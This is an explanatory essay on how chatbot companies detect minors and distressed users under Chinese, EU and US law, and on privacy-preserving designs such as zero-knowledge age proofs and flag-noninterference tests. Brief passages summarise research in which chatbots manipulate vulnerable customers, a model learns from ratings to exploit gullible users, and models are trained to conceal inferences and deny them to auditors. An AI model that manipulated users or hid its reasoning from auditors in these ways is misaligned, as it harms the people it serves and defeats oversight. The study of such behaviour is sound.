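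City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, sets out different responses for different levels of danger. If a company discovers that a user is having extreme mood swings, its chatbot must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows suicidal intent, or is suffering a major financial loss, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Signs of excessive dependence require a prominent reminder that the user is talking to AI.

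The draft the government published for comment in December 2025 was more demanding. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) would have required companies to be able to recognise a user's state and to assess users' emotions and dependence. It would also have required a person to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. The final measures contain neither requirement.

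The change may matter less than it seems. Companies must still promptly identify the safety risks that users face, and the official safety assessment examines how they identify extreme situations, so a company that chose not to look for such situations would find it hard to pass. But the final text gives companies more freedom to use a system that reacts to what someone writes without scoring every user's mood.

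The rules on minors are firmer. Companies must ask for users' ages, take effective measures to identify minors, move them to a minor mode and offer a way to appeal. They can't offer any minor a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. The draft would have applied minor mode to "suspected" minors, but the final text refers to users the company has identified as minors. This change could mean a higher threshold, though the final text doesn't specify one.

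In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures for using a single criterion to define vulnerable groups, and propose adding mental condition. This would extend the special protections to more of the people at risk, but it would also require companies to infer something much more sensitive than age.

The measures require companies to do all this while protecting users' privacy, but don't explain how. They prohibit sharing conversation data with third parties without the user's clear consent or another legal basis, and require separate consent before training models on the sensitive parts. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The power to stop a company from offering its service is probably a greater deterrent.

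### What the GDPR allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't ban profiling, but it requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as the user's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the user's own interests don't override. Age prediction can probably qualify as a legitimate interest, because protecting children is a strong interest and age is not one of the GDPR's specially protected kinds of data. The company would still have to explain the practice to users and use no more data than it needs. People have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interest, which fits with OpenAI's offer to consider objections to age prediction.

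Purpose limitation is the rule that a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Suppose a company records login times to keep accounts secure and later wants to use them to predict age. Without consent or a law that permits the reuse, it has to consider how closely the two purposes are related, what users would expect, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect users and what safeguards it has. Predicting age to protect a 15-year-old might pass this test, but using the resulting estimate to sell her diet products almost certainly wouldn't.

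Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Moving the nutritionist to a version for teenagers is probably not significant enough to count, but disabling an account that contains months of work might be.

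Having an employee approve every decision might not avoid the rule. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By analogy, an age score could be an automated decision if reviewers almost always followed it.

The GDPR can also push companies towards detection. The Italian authority that enforces it fined Character.AI and found, among other failings, that the company's age gate let a 15-year-old register.

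### Adverts and Article 28

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users whom they know, with reasonable certainty, to be minors. But it does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. The article has applied to platforms in general since February 2024.

This looks like the loophole in SB 243, because a platform that doesn't know a user's age can keep showing them targeted adverts. The EU accepted that risk to avoid giving platforms a legal reason to collect more data about everyone. But Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to take proportionate measures for their safety. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend age verification for high-risk services such as pornography, and age estimation for some others. Although Article 28 doesn't oblige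 platforms to process extra data, they can still estimate ages if the GDPR allows it.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to chatbots. The Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, and a private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't do that. A chatbot built into Instagram is closer to what the Act covers.

### Children's privacy in the United States

The US children's privacy rule, known as COPPA, can make it legally risky to check a child's age. A company needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, if its service is aimed at children or it actually knows the user is that young. But to check a user's age, the company may have to collect personal information, such as a selfie, before any parent has agreed.

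In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the COPPA rule, said it would not take action over data that general-audience services collect solely to check age. To qualify, a company must use the data for nothing else, delete them promptly, keep them secure, tell users about the check and have good reason to think its method is reasonably accurate. The law itself has not changed, and the FTC can withdraw this enforcement policy. State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA.

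The FTC's conditions suit a selfie check better than OpenAI's age predictor. A company can delete a selfie once it has checked the user's age. The predictor uses chat topics and login times, which the company also keeps for other reasons, so it would be harder to argue that it collected them solely to check age.

AB 2246, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1119, will also restrict profiling in California. It requires online services likely to attract children to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms, including by limiting how they profile children. Mondaq says AB 2246 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expects legal challenges to many of the new laws before they take effect.

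### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

EU laws mention vulnerable people many times, and Infantino and Crea (2025), in *Digital Vulnerability for All*, list more than a dozen such passages. Many are recitals, which help to interpret a law but impose no duties. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act is a real prohibition, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans an AI system if

- the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation,
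- this materially distorts the person's behaviour, as either its aim or its effect, and
- the distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that used the 15-year-old's insecurity to get her to take dangerous diet pills would probably meet all three conditions of the ban. Because the ban doesn't require intent, it could also cover a model that learned to exploit gullible users on its own, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

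The ban is much less useful against small harms. In Jiang and colleagues' test, a chatbot steered a customer who was short of money towards a $150 voucher and away from a $420 refund. The customer's poverty could well count as an economic situation, but a court might not consider a $270 loss significant.

An older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, doesn't require significant harm. It recognizes that people can be vulnerable because of their age, credulity, or a mental or physical infirmity. If a trader could reasonably foresee that a sales practice would distort the choices of such a group, a court judges the practice by its effect on the group's average member. A stored flag could therefore count against the company, because it would be hard to argue that a vulnerability it had already recorded was unforeseeable.

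Temporary vulnerabilities don't fit well into the AI Act's list. Long-term depression may be a disability, but a week of grief or feeling unattractive on a Monday morning is not. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques could apply in such cases, but it also requires significant harm.

### Why the emotion-recognition rules miss text

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do little to fill this gap, because they mostly don't apply to typed conversations. The Act defines an emotion-recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from *biometric* data, which come from processing a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. Companies that use such a system must tell the people exposed to it. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, although the resulting duties don't yet apply.

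If someone tells a chatbot aloud that they can't go on, software that infers despair from the tremor in their voice is doing emotion recognition, but software that infers it from a transcript is not. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 draw this distinction explicitly, treating the way someone types as biometric but not the content of what they write.

The ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission's guidelines limit it to such data by reading it together with the AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. On that reading, a school's chatbot could score pupils' written messages for sadness without breaching the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree.

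Lawmakers probably drew this line because they were worried about the use of cameras and microphones to read feelings from faces and voices, which is scientifically doubtful. But text can be revealing too, as Wang, Keedy and colleagues' study showed. For typed conversations, most of the protection has to come from the GDPR.

### May a chatbot store "probably depressed"?

Suppose a woman in Germany tells a chatbot over several evenings that she can't sleep, has stopped seeing friends and no longer enjoys anything. The company's software adds "probably depressed" to her account so that future replies will be more careful. No court seems to have ruled on a flag like this, but existing law on it is fairly clear.

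The flag is almost certainly health data. The GDPR's definition covers data about mental health that reveal something about a person's health status, and the Court of Justice has interpreted this broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though the customer might have been buying them for someone else. A company therefore can't avoid the definition by flagging a user as only "probably" vulnerable. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct, so a mistaken flag gets the same protection.

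Renaming the flag "mode B" would change nothing if the company used mode B only for people who seemed depressed. If it also put all new users and everyone who asked for gentler replies in mode B, the label would reveal much less.

The company could argue that its legal basis under the GDPR is a legitimate interest in not harming the user. It couldn't rely on California's duty to respond to suicidal users, because the GDPR's legal-obligation basis covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. To process health data, the company must also meet one of the conditions in Article 9.

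Most of these conditions don't fit. The emergency condition applies only if she is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and someone who can describe her week is usually capable. The health care condition requires a professional bound by secrecy. The condition for information she has made public doesn't apply to what she types in a private chat. The condition for substantial public interest requires a specific law, and there seems to be no EU-wide law that authorises general-purpose chatbots to keep such flags.

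The UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, does have such a law. A company there may process health data without consent if this is necessary to protect an at-risk person from harm and, for example, asking for consent would undermine the protection.

In Germany, that leaves explicit consent. The company would have to ask a separate, clear question, such as whether she wants it to remember signs of depression so that it can respond more carefully. A sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. She must be able to refuse without losing access to the chatbot, and to change her mind later. Her depression wouldn't automatically invalidate her consent. In *RTM v Bonne Terre*, the Court of Appeal in England treated a customer's vulnerability as irrelevant to consent, though that ruling doesn't bind EU courts.

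Deleting the flag after one reply would not fully avoid the problem, because Article 9 covers any processing, not just storage. On a strict reading, a company needs explicit consent even to let software scan a user's message for depression. It arguably also needs consent to give an ordinary reply to "I'm depressed", which suggests the rule is a poor fit for chatbots. A detector that keeps nothing is still easier to defend than a permanent label, because it uses less data and does less damage if it is wrong.

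**What may the company do with the flag?** If she consented only to more careful replies, the likely answers are:

| Use | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Careful replies or a helpline banner | Yes | She agreed to this |
| Alerting a friend | No, without further consent | Telling someone else is a different purpose |
| Training a distress classifier | No, without further consent | This is also a different purpose |
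| Automatically locking her account | Probably not | Article 22 may require explicit consent to the decision itself |
| Choosing adverts | No | She didn't agree, and online platforms can't use health data for this even with consent |

The company would also have to limit how long it keeps the depression flag. Because depression can pass, letting the flag expire after a few weeks would be easier to justify than storing it indefinitely. The user can ask for a copy at any time, have the flag corrected if it is wrong, or withdraw her consent and have it deleted.

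## Can detection be confined to protection?

Companies can largely confine detection to protection when they check age, because a user can prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else. This is harder with distress, because the evidence is the conversation itself. A company can delete a distress flag quickly, keep the flag from its advertising software and let outsiders test whether it has done both, but its chatbot can still read the messages that triggered the flag.

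The woman in Germany may have agreed only to more careful replies, but she can't see what else the company does with its record of her depression. Several designs would reduce how much she has to trust the company.

### Proving an age without an identity

The European Commission has built a free phone app that proves its owner is above a certain age. Seven countries are piloting it, and the Commission expects it to be available across the EU by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). The European Commission's *Threat Model* explains how it works. Suppose the nutritionist lives in France and a chatbot company asks them to prove they are an adult:

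1. They install the app and prove their age to an approved issuer, such as a bank or post office. They can use an electronic ID, or scan a passport and let the software compare their face with the photo.
2. The issuer sends the phone about 30 digitally signed proofs. Each contains only the statement that the holder is over 18.
3. When the chatbot company asks for a proof, the app shows the nutritionist who is asking. They approve the request with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan.
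4. The company checks the proof against an EU list of approved issuers. It doesn't contact the issuer, so the issuer never learns where the nutritionist used the proof.

The signature creates its own privacy problem. It is a long number that only the issuer can produce and anyone can check, so it also works like a serial number. If the nutritionist showed the same signed proof to a chatbot company and a gambling site, the two could compare numbers and learn that they shared a customer, and an issuer that had kept a copy could tell them the customer's name.

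A zero-knowledge proof solves this by convincing the company that the phone holds a valid signature without showing the signature. The idea is easier to see with two balls, one red and one green. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that the balls differ in colour, without revealing which is red:

1. Your friend holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't.
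2. Your friend shows you the balls again, and you say whether they swapped them.
3. You repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right every time would be about one in a million.

Your friend is now convinced, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

The app does something similar with arithmetic. The phone checks the signature itself, disguises the working with random numbers, and commits to it so that it can't change anything afterwards. It must then answer unpredictable questions about the working. A phone without a valid signature would almost certainly get some wrong, and the random numbers stop the answers from revealing the signature. In practice the phone derives the questions from the committed working, so it can send everything at once. The calculation also includes a fresh random number from the company, so a thief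 can't record a proof and reuse it.

At first the European Commission recommended zero-knowledge proofs but didn't require them. The digital-rights group EDRi criticised this in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*. According to its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, the Commission made zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory method in August 2026, but kept ordinary signed proofs as a fallback for phones that can't produce zero-knowledge ones. The app uses each ordinary proof only once, so two websites can't match a user's proofs. But an issuer that secretly kept copies could still work with a website to identify a user.

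EDRi's other objection still stands. The app excludes people who have no identity document or suitable smartphone. It can also exclude those who refuse a face scan, although an electronic ID lets some people avoid one.

If OpenAI accepted the app for appeals, the nutritionist could get the adult version of ChatGPT without sending Persona a selfie or passport. OpenAI would learn only that the nutritionist was over 18.

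The app can't stop an adult from helping a child. A parent sitting beside the 15-year-old can approve a check for her. The parent can also set up the app on her phone with their own identity, letting her pass checks alone for up to three months before the parent must prove their age again. The Commission accepts both risks. *Age Assurance v2.0* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a stricter design that encrypts the certificate with a key the phone recreates from the owner's biometrics at every use, so a child's face wouldn't unlock a parent's certificate. The Commission rejected biometric checks at every use as too invasive for a yes-or-no question about age.

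Failing to prove that you are an adult doesn't show that you are a child, which is good for privacy. Take the earlier example of 100 million minors and 900 million adults, and suppose a chatbot company gives the teenage version to everyone who hasn't proved they are an adult. If 30% of adults don't prove it, the teenage version has 370 million users, of whom only 27% are minors, so being in it reveals much less about a user's age. However, 270 million adults get restrictions meant for teenagers, six times as many as in the example with a predictor.

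### Age brackets from app stores

App stores can send a chatbot company a user's age bracket, so the company doesn't have to check the user's age itself. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that Claude's mobile app uses this information in certain US states, where new laws require stores to verify ages and share them with developers. If the store reports that someone is under 18, that person can't sign in.

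Anthropic can't see the store account or correct a wrong age. The user has to contact Apple or Google, and if a parent set the age when creating a family account, the parent may have to change it. The same mistake could lock an adult out of every app that relies on the store for the user's age.

An age bracket reveals less than a birth date, but it identifies children directly. Under California's AB 1043, the four brackets include "under 13" and "13 to 15", so a developer who wanted to find young users would no longer need a detector. If a 15-year-old opens an app every day, the developer can also work out her exact date of birth, because her bracket changes from "13 to 15" to "16 to 17" on her birthday. App stores could prevent this by updating everyone's bracket on a few fixed dates each year.

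Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants app stores to check users' ages. Apple and Google reply that they would have to collect unnecessary data even from adults who want harmless apps, as Duffy reports in *Europe rolls out online age verification app to protect young people* (2026). Both sides have an interest in giving the job to the other, but Apple and Google's objection is reasonable, because an adult who only wanted a calculator app might have to prove their age to get it.

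Neither method has an equivalent for distress. A bank can confirm someone's age from a document, but nobody can certify that a person is not in crisis, and even if someone could, the certificate could be wrong within an hour.

Encryption wouldn't help much even if such a certificate existed, because a zero-knowledge proof still reveals the statement it proves. That is usually harmless when the statement is "this person is over 18", but "this person is suicidal" may be the very thing the user wants to hide. The closest equivalent is a setting that lets people ask for gentler replies without giving a reason. It protects privacy best if many people use it for many different reasons, and it does nothing for someone who doesn't think to turn it on.

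### Discarding the result

A company that has to infer distress from a conversation can still limit how long it keeps the result. The detector can change one reply and store nothing, or keep its result until the chat ends. Keeping results for less time leaves less for an advertiser or thief to find later, but it also gives the detector less information to use.

| Result kept for | What the detector can use | What someone could find afterwards |
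|---|---|---|
| One reply | The conversation so far | No flag |
| One conversation | That conversation and earlier scores within it | No flag once the chat ends |
| A few weeks | Signs of a recent decline | A record of recent trouble |
| Indefinitely | Changes over months or years | A history of the user's mental health |

The last column covers only flags, which the company could recreate from any conversations it keeps.

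Running the detector on the user's phone works well for faces, because the phone can estimate an age and discard the video, as Discord says its selfie check does. It works less well for chats, because large chatbots run in data centres and the phone has to send the company the text anyway. If the phone also sent a request for a more careful reply, that request would flag the user as vulnerable.

The phone can avoid revealing the flag only if it provides the protection itself. Since 2021, Apple software has detected and blurred nude photos in children's messages on their own devices. A chatbot app could similarly display a helpline number without telling the company. The company would then not know how many people saw the number, and a teenager who controlled the phone might be able to switch the detector off.

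A detector that keeps no memory of earlier conversations will miss someone whose state worsens slowly. Suppose one user in 1,000 is becoming seriously depressed, and mildly gloomy conversations are twice as common among these people as among everyone else. After one such conversation, the odds that a user is in this group rise from 1 to 999 to 2 to 999, a probability of about 0.2%. After ten in a row, the odds are 1,024 to 999, or just over 50%. If the detector starts again with each conversation, its estimate never rises above about 0.2%. Gloomy conversations tend to cluster even in healthy people, so the real gain from memory would be smaller.

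OpenAI's temporary safety summaries are one compromise. The EU could require something similar under a law that the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* explains that the law would mainly restrict children's social media accounts, but it would also cover chatbots. According to the National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*, chatbots would by default not use a minor's earlier conversations unless the minor's safety required it. A chatbot could then use what the 15-year-old had said earlier about no longer eating, but not what she had said about her favourite band.

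That exception makes sense, but it means the details a company keeps are the most sensitive ones. A company could reduce the risk by storing a single score that falls over time unless new signs appear. A thief would learn less from the score than from written notes. But the score would still flag the user as vulnerable, and a reviewer would find it harder to see why it was high.

### Letting the flag only tighten the rules

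If a company does keep a flag, it can restrict what the flag is able to change. Let *x* be everything the company knows about a user and their conversation apart from the flag. Let *f* be 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off, and let *A*(*x*, *f*) be the set of actions the system may take. The flag only tightens the rules if, for every *x*,

*A*(*x*, 1) ⊆ *A*(*x*, 0).

The system may take an action toward a flagged user only if the rules would allow the same action without the flag. A helpline banner passes this test if the rules allow one in any conversation.

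This rule isn't enough by itself, because the system could make a permitted sales pitch more often to flagged users. A company can add a condition called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982 for protecting secrets in shared computer systems. Let *O*(*x*, *f*) be what the advertising, pricing or engagement system does. Noninterference requires that, for every *x*,

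*O*(*x*, 1) = *O*(*x*, 0).

If the system makes some choices at random, the probabilities must be the same with and without the flag.

An engineer can test both conditions by copying a customer's record and switching the flag on in the copy only. Suppose a shop does this and gets the following results:

| Part of the system | Flag off | Flag on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted replies | Plain answer, careful answer, warranty pitch | Plain answer, careful answer | Passes |
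| Warranty price | £40 | £40 | Passes |
| Reminder to return to the shop | After seven days | After one day | Fails |
| Adverts | Laptop bags | None | Fails |

The test should catch misuse like the reminder. But the last result is awkward, because hiding adverts from vulnerable people is one of the better uses of a flag. Strict noninterference would forbid OpenAI's policy of showing no adverts to accounts it predicts are under 18.

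A sensible exception would let a flag remove all adverts but never change which ones appear. The advertising software would choose adverts without access to the flag, and a separate program would then block all of them if the flag was on. This program shouldn't be able to block individual adverts, because it could then remove an advert for a cheap loan and leave one for an expensive loan.

The tighten-only rule has a similar weakness. If a flag stopped the airline's chatbot in Jiang and colleagues' test from recommending the refund, it would follow the rule, because it would only remove permitted replies, but the customer could lose $270. The flag should therefore remove only replies that could harm the user, and somebody has to decide which replies those are.

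The engineer's test can also miss effects that build up over time. Suppose the flag makes replies more cautious, and a teenager who finds them dull starts leaving earlier. If the engagement system sends extra reminders to people who leave early, the flag affects it indirectly, even though it never reads the flag. By then *x* already contains the flag's effects, so switching the flag off for one step changes nothing. To detect this effect, the engineer would have to run both copies for several simulated weeks.

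### Exploiting someone without reading the flag

A company can pass all these tests and still exploit vulnerable people. The detector *d* calculates the flag *f* from the information *x* that the company already has, so *f* = *d*(*x*). Any other software that receives *x* can make a similar calculation.

Suppose a user writes that they have lost their job and can't sleep. The distress classifier flags them, and the company hides the flag from its advertising software. If that software can read the message, it can still use it to choose an advert for an expensive loan. The software would choose the same advert with the flag off, so it satisfies noninterference. Jiang and colleagues' chatbots used customers' money troubles against them without a flag to read.

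Language models also form internal representations of the user that aren't stored in any database. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues studied a version of Llama 2, a Meta model that is now very old. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it processes text. The probes could predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in invented conversations.

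A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the researchers also shifted the model's internal numbers towards those for a different kind of user. The model's answers changed, which is better evidence that it was using the information. The researchers then built a dashboard that showed people what the model had inferred about them and let them change those inferences. Nineteen people tried the dashboard, and the results suggested it helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control.

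A user may not be able to correct a model's inferences about them just by telling it the truth. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández gave newer models conversations with stereotypical clues about the user's background. For some groups, the models' inferences persisted even after the user said they belonged to a different group. Adjusting the models' internal numbers towards the stated identity effectively corrected the inferences.

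Both studies concern demographic traits, and neither tested whether the models exploited anyone. Still, their results make it doubtful that deleting a flag from the database also removes the information from the model.

Removing that knowledge from the model is difficult too. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small neural networks to process tweets while hiding facts such as the author's race, age or gender. The classifier they used as an opponent during training did no better than guessing, but a new one trained afterwards still recovered some of the information. A company that claimed to have removed signs of vulnerability would therefore need to test the claim with a classifier it hadn't used in training.

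Complete removal would also defeat the purpose of detection, because the chatbot needs to recognise a user's despair to respond kindly. A probe used to watch for misuse would be another distress classifier, because it detects the model's representation of the user's despair.

So it may be more useful to limit what commercial software receives. An advertising system that gets only a broad topic, such as "travel", has much less to exploit than one that gets the whole conversation. Some topics, such as "debt", would still reveal a lot, so the company might have to withhold them.

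The model that writes the replies needs the user's text, so the company can't withhold it. The company can keep sales goals out of that model's instructions, which removes the direct incentive that Jiang and colleagues tested. It would also have to be careful about training on user ratings, because Williams and colleagues' model learned from them to exploit gullible users without being instructed to.

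### Checking from outside

Outsiders can look for exploitation by creating pairs of accounts that are as similar as possible, except that one appears vulnerable. They send the same requests from both and compare the replies, adverts and prices. For example, both accounts might ask for loan advice, with one adding that money is extremely tight.

These testers can't switch the flag by itself. They have to change what one account types, so *x* changes along with *f*. If only the vulnerable account sees the expensive loan, the cause could be the flag or the words. Either would be bad for the customer, but the company would have to fix different software in each case.

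The number of accounts needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a chatbot makes a manipulative sales pitch in 5% of conversations with ordinary users. If the rate for vulnerable users is 15%, testers need about 140 conversations with each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate is 7%, they need about 2,200 with each group. A 2-percentage-point difference could still affect many people on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

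Australia bars under-16s from social media, and testers in a trial there created 50 accounts with a declared age of 16. Reuters reports that the platforms asked none of them for proof of age. If the 50 accounts were a random sample, the true rate of requests could still be almost 6%. The result is good evidence that the platforms rarely question users who say they are 16, but it can't show how many 15-year-olds got in, because no children used the test accounts.

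Test accounts may be too new for an age predictor to judge, and they have other limits. A company could recognise the testers and treat them better than its customers, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Testers can also vary only the clues they think of. If they had varied only age and mood, they could have missed the exploitation in the experiment by Williams and colleagues where the clue was a favourite colour.

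Regulators and auditors with access to a company's systems could change the flag while keeping everything else the same, inspect which programs had read it, and check that the company deleted it on time. They could also test the model directly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to assume the user was a particular gender but deny knowing it. Auditors could often uncover the secret, for example by writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Asking a chatbot whether it treats lonely people differently is therefore a poor test, but someone with deeper access may be able to find out.

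| Question | Outsiders with test accounts | Auditors with internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Do apparently vulnerable users get different treatment? | Yes, if the difference is large enough | Yes |
| Does the flag itself cause it? | Rarely | Yes, by switching only the flag |
| Does the company delete flags on time? | No | Yes, in the systems they can inspect |
| How many vulnerable users does the detector miss? | No | Only if they know who is vulnerable |
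| Can they rule out exploitation? | No | No |

The proposed KIDS Act would leave much of the checking to companies themselves. Independent auditors would have only a limited role, assessing the compliance plans of very large social networks and video platforms, according to the National Law Review. Chatbot companies would have to test for risks before launch and, unless they were small, monitor their products afterwards.

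A company could publish its detector's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it actually uses, with separate figures by age, language and disability. These would show how often each group misses out on protection or gets it by mistake. They would not show whether the company exploits the people it detects, since it could run an excellent detector and sell the results.

An auditor could check the error rates of age detection against documents from volunteers. To check distress detection, clinicians would have to judge a sample of conversations, including some the detector hadn't flagged, and they would sometimes disagree. At a base rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about 15 real cases. So auditors would have to read many private conversations to estimate how often the detector missed someone, unless users agreed to share theirs.

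### What a changed answer reveals

Protection has to change something the user sees, and anyone else who uses the same device may see it too. If the 15-year-old's brother borrows her laptop and finds a suicide helpline banner in her last chat, he may learn something she hasn't told anyone. A controlling partner could learn the same thing about an adult, and security on the company's servers would not prevent either disclosure.

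Noninterference can't hold for the protective reply, because the reply has to depend on the flag. The brother may also draw the wrong conclusion. In the earlier example of a distress classifier with 99% specificity, only about 12% of flags were correct. He is unlikely to know that and may confront his sister about a short story.

A company can make the flag less obvious by using the same gentle wording for several situations or by leaving the banner out of the saved chat. But if the banner isn't saved, someone who comes back the next night to look for the number won't find it there.

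## Would protecting everyone work better than detecting some?

If a helpline banner appeared in every chat, the 15-year-old's brother would learn nothing about her from seeing it. If a company protects all its users in the same way, there is no flag for an advertiser, a thief or a relative to find, but people who don't need the protection get it too. How much they lose depends on the protection. A ban on discussing very restrictive diets would get in the way of the nutritionist's work, but a ban on manipulative sales pitches would not.

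### Why everyone might need protection

The fullest case for universal protection comes from consumer law. EU law assumes that the average consumer is reasonably careful and well informed, and treats vulnerable consumers as an exception. But Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that online markets make nearly everyone vulnerable.

They blame the design of online services more than customers' weaknesses. A company can change what people see at any time, show different versions to different users and keep whichever earns the most. One of their examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players catch virtual creatures. Its maker, Niantic, sells incubators for hatching virtual eggs. Niantic can change which creatures hatch, see how this affects sales, and then offer a bulk discount during an event that features the popular ones. It doesn't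 need to know which players are impulsive, because the experiments show what makes people buy.

People also become more vulnerable the longer they use a service, because the company learns more about them and they may find it harder to leave. The paper appeared before ChatGPT, but this point fits chatbots well, since people tell them far more than they tell a game.

Helberger and colleagues distinguish *dispositional* vulnerability, a weakness that has not yet led to harm, from *occurrent* vulnerability, which has taken effect. They hold that everyone has the dispositional kind to some degree, without claiming that everyone is equally vulnerable. A company that holds a profile of what persuades its customers makes them dispositionally vulnerable to manipulation, even if it never uses the profile. On this view, a stored vulnerability flag is a problem even before anyone misuses it.

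They would therefore place the legal duty on the design of the service. They suggest that the EU expand its list of practices that are always unfair, for example by banning the use of psychological profiles to pressure people emotionally to buy. Regulators then wouldn't have to prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone. The law blog Transformative Private Law describes similar proposals from BEUC, a European consumer group, including "fairness by design" and bans on more kinds of deceptive interface.

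This argument is about companies exploiting their customers, which is only one way a chatbot can do harm. Nobody is exploiting the 15-year-old when a chatbot gives her an accurate answer about crash diets. She and the nutritionist may be equally easy to manipulate, but the diet is much more dangerous for her. So the argument supports protecting everyone from manipulation better than it supports restricting everyone's information.

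### Goanta's objections

Once the law accepts that vulnerability depends on the situation, it could go on to tailor protection to each person. Catalina Goanta, a law professor at Utrecht University, argues against this in a post for an Oxford law blog. Goanta, in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, makes four objections:

- *It can crowd out protection for groups.* Children, people with addictions and people with poor digital skills will always need extra protection, and individual assessments could distract from it.
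- *It fragments the law.* If a company's duties depend on each customer's condition, the company can't know in advance what the law requires. Courts in different EU countries would also reach different answers.
- *Profiling is inaccurate.* She considers predictions of people's susceptibility and future behaviour too unreliable to justify individual legal consequences.
- *It looks at interfaces while people still deceive.* Influencers hide the fact that a company is paying them, and scammers lie, however well a platform designs its buttons.

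The objection about accuracy is strong against a flag such as "easily persuaded", since there is little evidence that anyone can measure this well. It is weaker against age, because a document can show someone's real age when a predictor gets it wrong. The objection about fragmented law matters less if a chatbot company varies its replies by choice, since the same law can still apply to everyone. The point about deception does apply to chatbots, because in a real business a person would have to write a hidden sales goal like those in Jiang and colleagues' test.

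Goanta also objects to the universal view, on which everyone is vulnerable online. She writes that if anyone is vulnerable online, "that means nobody is vulnerable". If the law protects everybody equally, a child has no special claim to help. Helberger and colleagues answer that people are vulnerable to different degrees, but this helps only if someone can tell the degrees apart. According to a second post on Transformative Private Law, the universal view offers no good way to do so.

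Goanta tentatively suggests expecting less diligence from the average consumer, which she says the EU's Court of Justice has already begun to do. A chatbot company could do something similar by keeping a separate mode for children and making the ordinary version safer for adults.

### Treating adults like adults

OpenAI's case for detection starts from adults' freedom. Altman wrote that the company internally described its principle as "Treat our adult users like adults", which meant extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. For teenagers, he put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. If the same rules applied to everyone, OpenAI would have to either refuse to help an adult novelist write a scene about suicide or give teenagers the same help.

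If everyone got the teenage version, adults would lose less today than they would have under Altman's plan, because the adult mode was shelved. That mode might have allowed fuller discussion of sexual health and relationships, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

Not everyone agrees that being an adult is enough, either. Some adults are vulnerable too, and an age check doesn't identify them. One of the wellbeing advisers who opposed OpenAI's adult mode warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

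Protecting everyone can also mean treating people as if they can't cope. Suppose a woman who has managed her depression for 20 years asks how to adjust her routine for the winter. If every answer includes a helpline number, she may reasonably find it condescending, and she may stop asking. Detection has the same problem, and unlike a helpline number shown to everyone, it involves a judgment about her in particular. Helberger and colleagues report that critics of sorting people into vulnerable groups call the practice stigmatising and patronising.

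The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished *soft* paternalism, which interferes with a choice only when the person may not be choosing freely or may not know the facts, from *hard* paternalism, which overrules even informed and voluntary choices. Soft paternalism is much easier to defend, and a chatbot can practise it by asking the woman a question before deciding how to answer, which gives her a chance to say that she is fine.

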